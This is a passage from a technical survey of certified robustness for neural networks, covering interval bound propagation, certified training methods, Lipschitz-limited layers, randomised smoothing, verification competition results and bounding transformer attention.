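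To test the effect of depth, Mao and colleagues used IBP to train CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. Overfitting cannot explain the fall, because the networks had trained on these images. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose. This suggests that training had to restrict the deeper networks more severely to keep IBP's intervals small, which left those networks less able to fit the data.

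By contrast, when Mao and colleagues widened a seven-layer network from 0.5 to 16 times its usual width, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, though by smaller and smaller amounts. The two experiments do not compare depth and width equally, because making a network 16 times as wide multiplies its parameters by roughly 256. But a lack of parameters cannot explain why the deeper networks did worse.

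Widening the network raised certified accuracy on new images only slightly. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, networks two or four times as wide did better in 10 of 11 comparisons, by at most 1.2 percentage points. In the other comparison, which used IBP training on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, certified accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

Narrow layers also make verification harder. Images can often be compressed into far fewer numbers than they have pixels and then restored without loss, but a box around an image gets wider in the process. Mao and colleagues calculate how much wider when one random linear layer compresses data that vary in only k ways and another restores them. With many pixels and k = 50, the best possible interval for each restored pixel is on average about 5.6 times as wide as the original, and IBP's is about 32 times as wide. A network therefore needs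 wide layers to verify well with IBP, even when the data are simple.

These results also show that depth can make a network harder to verify without making it less robust. IBP training worked best with seven layers, while the WideResNets that do best under AutoAttack have 70 or more.

### The limits of intervals and relaxations

IBP's bounds can stay loose even in very small regions. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −r and r, the output lies between 0 and r, but IBP gives a range from 0 to 2r because it allows both units to reach r at once. This range is twice as wide as it should be, however small r is.

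Mao and colleagues cite a general result from 2022 by Mirman and colleagues, which shows that networks cannot represent a function precisely under IBP if the function has points where it is not invertible, such as the turning point of the absolute value at zero. However, Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks that IBP can certify can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. The remaining error can therefore be very small, but it still matters if the range of the output is even smaller.

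Linear relaxation can give loose bounds even when each unit is relaxed as tightly as possible. For a single unstable unit, the tightest convex shape (one without dents) that contains the ReLU is a triangle, formed by the two straight parts of the ReLU and the line that joins their ends. CROWN replaces the two lower sides with one line, while a linear programming solver can use the whole triangle. For the network that subtracts one copy of ReLU(x) from another, the output is always 0, but using the full triangles still gives an upper bound of 0.5, the same as CROWN's. Shmuel and Katz note that this "convex relaxation barrier", which Salman and colleagues described in 2019, limits every method that relaxes each unit separately.

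Constraints on several units at once can get past the barrier, but there are many possible groups of units. Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 121 unstable units in one MNIST network, which gives about 7,000 pairs and 288,000 groups of three. According to Shmuel and Katz, existing methods calculate constraints for every unit, solve mixed-integer problems, or can be used only after the verifier has started splitting cases. Their method uses the rules that verifiers already use to choose which unit to split. These rules select units whose separate relaxations are too loose, which is also where a joint constraint should help most.

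No relaxation can be both fast and exact for every network unless P = NP. A program that could always find the exact maximum of a network's output in polynomial time could solve 3-SAT by maximizing the output of Soltanalian's network. More elaborate constraints can reduce the number of cases a verifier has to split, but for the hardest networks they take too long to compute or remain too loose.

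## Training and modifying deep networks so that they can be certified

Engineers can make a deep network easier to certify by training its weights so that a verifier's bounds are tight, by using layers that never enlarge a change in their input, or by replacing the network's single answer with a vote over its answers on noisy copies of the input. All three methods reduce accuracy.

### Training on a computed bound

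Adversarial training lowers the error on the worst input that an attack finds, while certified training lowers the error on the worst output that a bound allows. For each training image, IBP gives a lower limit on the true class's lead over each rival, valid for every input within the radius. The IBP loss is the ordinary training error, calculated as if these lower limits were the real leads. With two classes and a lower limit m, it is

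IBP loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Suppose the true class leads by 3 on the unaltered image and by 1 at the worst point within the radius. An attack finds a point where the lead is 1.5, and IBP gives a lower bound of −1 on the lead.

| Lead used in the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| On the unaltered image | 3 | 0.05 |
| At the point the attack found | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| At the true worst point | 1 | 0.31 |
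| IBP's lower limit | −1 | 1.31 |

Ideally, training would lower the third of these losses, but computing it would take an exact verifier at every step. The attack's figure is too low and IBP's is too high. In the original method, Gowal and colleagues kept training stable by raising the radius gradually from zero and by mixing in the error on unaltered images. Later methods mostly change which loss the network trains on:

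- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward calculation for the output, then moves towards plain IBP as training goes on.
- SABR runs a PGD attack and applies IBP only to a small box around the point it finds. If the box has a tenth of the full radius, a radius of 8/255 shrinks to 0.8/255.
- MTL-IBP adds the two losses with a weight α, as α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (attack's loss). In the example, α = 0.1 gives 0.31, the same as the true worst case.

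IBP and CROWN-IBP train on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss on an image is evidence that the network can be proved robust on that image. SABR and MTL-IBP lose this property because their losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN still has to check each test image after training.

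### Why looser bounds train better

Training on CROWN's bounds produces worse networks than training on IBP's, even though CROWN's bounds are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who attribute this to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

A small example shows how a tight bound can jump. A common version of CROWN gives an unstable unit's lower line a slope of 1 if the upper limit u is larger than −l, and a slope of 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with a shortcut outputs x − ReLU(x), which is never above 0. If l is −1 and u is slightly below 1, the slope is 0 and CROWN's upper bound is about 1. If u is slightly above 1, the slope is 1 and the bound is x − x = 0. Training follows the gradient, which does not reflect the jump on either side of it. IBP's bound for this network is u, which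 is looser but changes smoothly.

IBP training also tightens IBP's own bounds, as Mao and colleagues found, whereas training on other relaxations does not.

There is little theory on when IBP training succeeds. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that it can reach zero error on the training data in a wide network with one hidden layer, provided the radius is below a certain limit. Above that limit, their proof fails for any width. The limit shrinks with the cube of the number of training examples and the 2.5th power of the number of inputs. For MNIST, the product of these two terms is about 4 × 10²¹, so the theorem covers no radius used in practice. IBP training works on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, so the restriction probably comes from the proof technique.

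### What fair tuning changed

Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings of four methods with the same automatic search, using seven-layer convolutional networks and 300 trials per method and benchmark. They kept the configurations that no other configuration of the same method beat on both clean and certified accuracy. For each method, the table gives the configuration with the highest certified accuracy among those they list, with clean accuracy first.

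| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

Careful tuning helped considerably at the two smaller radii. In a 2025 benchmark, CROWN-IBP had reached 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and SABR had reached 30.6% and 21.0% on TinyImageNet. The newer methods are also clearly better than plain IBP at these radii.

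At a radius of 8/255, plain IBP, the oldest method in the table, has the highest certified accuracy. Another IBP configuration reaches 52.6% clean and 35.1% certified accuracy, so SABR's advantage is about two points of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues describe the progress at larger radii since the first IBP methods as marginal.

AD-CERT, a newer method, adds little at this radius. It trains a network both to minimize the IBP loss and to give the same answers under attack as an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on clean images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports 53.7% clean and 35.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 28.2% beat every earlier published result it was compared with, but Kaulen and colleagues got 30.7% just by tuning MTL-IBP.

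All these figures are probably too high. Like most earlier researchers, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test images, which lets a method benefit from those images' peculiarities. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the results were worse in every case at 2/255 and in nearly every case at 8/255. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. Some of the drop could also come from training on fewer images.

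The AD-CERT experiments give a direct measure of the price, because teacher and student have the same architecture:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| 2/255 | Certifiable student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
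| 8/255 | Certifiable student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The certified accuracies of zero are estimates from ten images per teacher, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds. Certified training nearly closed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, leaving about one point at 8/255, but it lowered clean accuracy by 20 points.

Verification also takes up a large part of the computing time. Verifying the SABR networks from one CIFAR-10 search took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the ranking of configurations unchanged.

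Very deep networks have not so far done best under certified training. Kaulen and colleagues compared architectures with five, seven and nine layers at 2/255, and the best trade-offs they list came from networks with five or seven layers. A wide seven-layer design did especially well. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that IBP's bounds loosen rapidly with depth even in a network that cannot enlarge a change to its input. The paper's example is a stack of orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their Euclidean length. By the paper's formula, IBP's intervals are more than 100 billion times too wide after ten random orthogonal layers of width 500.

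### Layers that cannot enlarge a change

For networks like this, it is better to bound the length of a change than to put an interval around each unit. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network at any depth, and the certified Euclidean radius at an input is

radius = (highest score − next highest score) / √2

One run of the network gives both scores, so the certificate is almost free.

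The top class's lead over the runner-up indicates robustness only when the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave the top class a lead of 10.2, but this fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave a lead of only 0.34, but its prediction was certified to stay the same within a distance of about 0.24.

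Dividing each weight matrix by its norm is enough to keep the constant below 1. But the resulting layers may shrink most signals, so after many layers all the scores are nearly equal and the radii are tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal. An early approach, Parseval networks, adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality during training. The penalty competes with the classification error, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal and the exact guarantee is lost.

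Other designs build orthogonality into the layer. For any square table θ, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal, where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns swapped. In two dimensions, the exponent has the form

θ − θᵀ = [0, −a; a, 0]

and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Training can change a freely and the layer remains a rotation. The extra cost can be small: *Orthogonium* (2026), a library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

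The activation function after each layer also matters. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which reduces the signal's norm, while the absolute value preserves it. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant if they use ReLU with shortcut connections or replace ReLU with sorting within small groups of values. Limiting the constant therefore need not prevent a network from representing a good two-class classifier. Nobody has proved an equivalent result for functions with several outputs.

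The training loss has to reward large leads explicitly, because a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, as an ordinary network can. A typical loss is max(0, √2 × ε − lead), which is zero once the image has a certified radius of ε. As with certified training, a larger ε lowers clean accuracy.

### Depth and accuracy of Lipschitz-limited networks

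Until recently, most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters and did poorly on large datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by a small rotation. A few terms of a series approximate this rotation well, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. Hu and colleagues also prove that, for a single-channel image with wrap-around edges, the only convolutions that preserve all distances are those that shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions and instead shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

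| Training data and target | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% at 36/255, 43.3% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255, 55.8% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet, small radius | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |
| ImageNet, large radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

These radii are Euclidean, and they are much less demanding than they look beside the ℓ∞ radii used in certified training. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one pixel value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two thirds of a step each. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows all of them to change by eight steps each. The 81.7% here and the 35.8% of AD-CERT therefore measure robustness to very different perturbations.

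*LipNeXt* also contains a test of depth at a fixed number of parameters, which experiments on empirical robustness mostly lack. Hu and colleagues trained networks of about one billion parameters on 400 of the ImageNet classes:

| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
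| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

Increasing the depth sixteenfold changed certified accuracy by 0.3 points, and a network of intermediate depth did best. When the width was held at 2,048 instead, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. Hu and colleagues report one figure per configuration, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The results fit the amplification argument, in which depth does harm when layer norms are above 1 but not when they are 1, and count against the idea that having many layers is a problem in itself.

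For ℓ∞ changes, the certificate works the same way with a divisor of 2 instead of √2, but the layers need a different design. SortNet, whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, has 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This certified accuracy is the highest in the comparison, 4.6 points above AD-CERT's. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is much lower than AD-CERT's, at 56.9% against 65.1%.

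Self-attention makes transformers hard to limit in this way, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Rounding and careless estimates of the constant can also invalidate certificates. The usual way to compute a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant look too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who exploited flaws in the code of one well-known method. The code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded on most of them.

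### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. It runs the network on each copy and returns the class the network predicts most often. The method does not change the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an attacker can move the input without changing the returned class.

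Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the network classifies a share p of the noisy copies of x as A, where p is above ½. The attacker moves x by a distance r in some direction. The proof assumes nothing about the network except p, so it has to cover the network with that p whose share of copies classified as A would fall the most.

Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Points far along the attacker's direction become more common, and the increase grows with distance in that direction. The worst network therefore outputs B at the points furthest in that direction and A everywhere else. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, so it is a linear classifier.

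For this classifier only the noise along the attacker's direction matters, and that noise is a single Gaussian number. Let Φ(t) be the chance that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For A to win a share p, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

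This stays above ½ as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

so σΦ⁻¹(p) is the certified Euclidean radius. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 80% gives a radius of 0.42 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. If the vote share is all that is known, no larger radius is provable, because the worst network really would change its answer just beyond it.

The derivation does not depend on the number of layers or the type of unit, so a network with 1,000 layers gets the same radius as one with a single layer if the top class receives the same share of votes in both. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. Smoothing thus gives any deep network the kind of certificate a linear classifier already has.

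### The ceiling, and what noise costs

In practice nobody knows p exactly, and a lower limit has to come from a finite number of votes. If all of n votes agree, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit at 99.9% confidence is

p ≥ 0.001^(1/n)

For 100,000 unanimous votes, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for an input on which the network never errs. A million unanimous votes would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

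A larger radius needs more noise, and noise hides the content of the image. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, each row uses the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy at that radius:

| Euclidean radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

The network also has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary training does not teach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives this as the reason smoothing an ordinary network works poorly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes one comparison on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Certified accuracy was 12.8% with an ordinarily trained network and 60.4% with one trained on noisy images, though this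 comparison used a different kind of noise and measured the sum of all pixel changes. Alternatively, a denoiser, often a diffusion model of the kind that generates images, can clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier processes it.

No single noise level suits every image. Suppose one image's top class wins 99% of votes at σ = 0.25 but 60% at σ = 1. The image's certified radius is 0.58 at the lower level and 0.25 at the higher. Another image, whose top class wins 99% at both levels, has radii of 0.58 and 2.33. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each input. The choice must not change within the certified region, or an attacker could alter the prediction by altering σ. They therefore use a second smoothed network to choose σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75,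 this raised certified accuracy by a fifth compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method takes about 60% more computing than standard smoothing.

### What a smoothing certificate covers

The guarantee is statistical. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong, or about ten in a test set of 10,000 images. More votes can reduce this risk but not remove it.

The guarantee also covers only the vote, so an adversarial example may still fool the network when it runs once on an image without noise. A product that relies on the certificate must therefore take the vote every time it makes a prediction. About 100 runs are enough for a prediction, but a certificate based on 100,000 runs takes 100 seconds at 1,000 runs a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reduces the computation nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of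 the noise on a linear approximation of the network.

Gaussian smoothing is poorly suited to ℓ∞ changes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the set of changes it can certify from the vote shares alone is exactly a ball in Euclidean distance. Changing all d values of an image by ε moves it a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so the ball has to be that large to cover every ℓ∞ change of size ε. The table shows what this means at ε = 8/255:

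| Images | Values per image | Euclidean radius needed | Smallest σ, with 100,000 unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 would hide the content of an ImageNet photograph. Higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, which partly makes up for this. Doubling an image's height and width doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels also halves the noise. This fully compensates only if the extra pixels add no new information. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to certify regions of other shapes.

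### Guarantee, cost and accuracy compared

| | Certified training | Lipschitz-limited layers | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Proof about the network | Proof about the network | Statistical, about the vote |
| Usual measure of change | ℓ∞ | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Cost of one certificate | Up to 1,000 seconds of verification | One run | About 100,000 runs |
| Depth | Five to seven layers in the best results | Little effect from 8 to 128 layers | No limit |
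| Largest common benchmark | TinyImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |

On ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% of images in 2019, with 57% clean accuracy. LipNeXt certified 22.4% in 2026, with 41.0% clean accuracy and two billion parameters. A user who chooses LipNeXt because they need certainty and a fast answer therefore gives up about 15 points on both measures. The difference reflects how much accuracy a network loses when every layer must obey the Lipschitz limit, since smoothing can use any network that stays accurate under noise.

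For ℓ∞ changes at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap to empirical robustness is larger. The best adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while AD-CERT certifies 35.8%, about 38 points less. AD-CERT's seven-layer teacher network has 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, only about six points above its student's certified accuracy. The other 32 points separate this teacher from Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has 94 layers and trained on far more images. Most of the gap at this radius thus comes from the small networks and datasets that certified training still uses, and a smaller part comes from requiring a proof.

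## How large a network can be verified today

Verifiers have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, yet they still fail on many problems involving networks with fewer than 100,000. A parameter count therefore means little without the number of inputs, how much they are allowed to change, and the time limit.

### The annual competition

Most of the comparable results come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. The teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. Those supported by at least half the teams go into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track.

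The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points to give the best tool on each benchmark a score of 100, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

Seven tools competed in the 2025 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The July 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and 3,618 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track. It settled 3,164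 of that track's 3,373 problems, or 94%.

A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and settled 3,108 problems, finishing ahead of tools that other teams had developed for years. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines established methods with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new.

Another entry, SuperSimple, uses only basic methods. It tries a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the problem. It settled 1,551 regular-track problems, or 46%, without any case splitting.

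### What the winning verifier settled

The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on seven benchmarks. The time is the average per problem where the limits vary or the competition report gives only a total.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed change | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges set by each property | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
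| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Box around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Two-input test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Each input from −2 to 2 | 10 minutes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor camera motion | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera moves of about 0.00001 m or 0.00025° | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
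| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15 brightness steps | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the older problems. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours on one property in the ACAS Xu benchmark. Three tools now settle every problem in that benchmark within the 116-second limit.

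The traffic-sign networks have about a hundredth as many parameters as VGG-16, but no tool proved any property of them. These are binarised networks, which restrict most weights to −1 or 1 to save memory and energy. They also replace ReLU with a function that jumps between two values, so the usual relaxations of ReLU do not apply.

### Why parameter counts mislead

VGG-16 is a 2014 classifier for ImageNet photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Some of these properties allow every pixel to change, but the benchmark's description gives no radius for them, so they cannot be compared with results at 1/255 or 8/255.

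The properties in which one pixel changes are much easier to verify than the size of the network suggests. Only three of the 150,528 inputs vary, one for each colour. The first layer has 64 filters that each cover three by three pixels, so the change reaches at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The others have fixed values that the verifier can compute exactly. The effect spreads in later layers, but the values of many units there will change too little to switch them on or off.

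The location of the parameters also affects how hard a network is to verify. About 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters belong to a single layer with 4,096 units. Those weights take up memory, but the layer can add at most 4,096 unstable units to the problem.

The largest of the two-input test networks has 67 million parameters, but many of its weights are zero. Because these networks have only two inputs, a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces and bound the output on each. Five tools settled all 32 problems on these networks. α,β-CROWN also settled 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, with an average time limit of 17 minutes.

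The camera-motion networks have thousands of inputs, but the property covers only a tiny change in the camera's position or angle. A movement of 0.00001 m is a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a moving robot vibrates, so the 93 proofs give little assurance for the indoor robots that motivated the benchmark.

By contrast, the vision transformers are hard to verify even though they are tiny. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and used a simpler type of normalisation, which left them with clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN still could not settle 77 of the 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is doubtful because ACT gave wrong verdicts on other benchmarks and this one contains few known counterexamples that could expose an error.

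The number of unstable units is often a better guide to difficulty, and it can change without any change in what the network computes. A unit that is always on passes its input z to the next layer unchanged. The expression

c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

also equals z for any constant c. If z can be above or below c, however, this version has two unstable units where the original had none. A benchmark called Relusplitter uses this idea to turn existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 of its problems, while SuperSimple settled 52. Two networks can therefore be equally robust, because they compute the same function, and still differ greatly in how easily a verifier can prove it.

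### Why solved shares are not robustness rates

The share of problems a tool settles includes counterexamples as well as proofs. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on the sentence filter, but 61% of its answers were counterexamples.

Many benchmark designers also select problems for their difficulty. The vision transformer benchmark excludes every image for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, and every image that a CROWN-like method could easily certify. The 61.5% that α,β-CROWN proved therefore doesn't estimate the share of CIFAR-10 images that these networks classify robustly. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also excludes images that CROWN could certify, but it keeps some with known adversarial examples to catch faulty verifiers.

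A new benchmark shows how much the choice of test images can affect the share of problems a verifier settles. Konstantin Kaulen trained six seven-layer convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. Kaulen then chose ten images per network for the competition, six of which had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of these 60 problems (63%) with an average limit of six minutes.

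The full set of runs also shows how the limits of verification can distort a comparison between networks. These are the results for two CIFAR-10 networks with 3,072 inputs, at a radius of 2/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

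The last column assumes that every image that timed out is robust. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two. The results show only that its robustness is harder to prove. At a radius of 8/255, only 1.3% of runs timed out for each network, so the verifier's time limit hardly affects the comparison between them at that radius.

### Splitting the work between processors

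Verifiers can also run out of memory. α,β-CROWN normally stores the whole network and the coefficients of CROWN's bounds on one GPU. For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways of dividing this load between two GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores half of every weight table and does half of the calculation. For a network with that layer, at a radius of 0.01, peak memory fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. In deeper networks, the GPUs would have to exchange data repeatedly to calculate CROWN bounds for the hidden units, so the method uses IBP for these units, which makes the final bounds looser. On MNIST networks with layers of 256 units, at a radius of 0.02, the bounds hardly changed for the shallowest network,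 but they were off by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The bounds were still valid, but an error of 792 makes them nearly useless for telling classes apart.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each GPU stores half of every layer's weights, assembles the full set just before computing that layer, and then deletes the assembled copy. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide, fully connected networks. Combined with branch and bound, the method proved a property of a CIFAR-100 network with about 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs.

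During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each unit took up more memory than the weights, and this method does not divide the slopes. Extra memory also does not reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check, although more processors could check more cases at once.

### Bounding a transformer

Transformers contain operations that ordinary ReLU networks do not. In self-attention, the network calculates how relevant each token is to every other token by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A verifier has to bound each product from only a range of possible values for each number.

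If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, their product can't exceed either of them. An earlier method always uses q as the upper bound. When q is 0.9 and k is 0.1, that gives a bound of 0.9, while using k would give 0.1 and the true product is 0.09. The smaller of q and k is always the better bound, but which one is smaller depends on the input, so the combined bound is no longer a linear function that CROWN can carry through the network.

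Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, solve this by writing the smaller limit with a ReLU:

min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

The verifier can then relax this ReLU like any other. With a slope α between 0 and 1, the upper bound becomes (1 − α)q + αk, so a slope of 0 gives the first limit and a slope of 1 gives the second. One version of the method chooses a limit by a simple rule, and another searches for the best slope as α-CROWN does. Liu and colleagues tested both on ten small transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, with 140 problems each. On most problems, the bounds were more precise than those of the earlier method, but they took longer to compute.

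After these products, a function called softmax turns the relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint. Suppose the weights for three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that the first token has the largest weight. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token leads by 0.2. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the constraint in their bounds.

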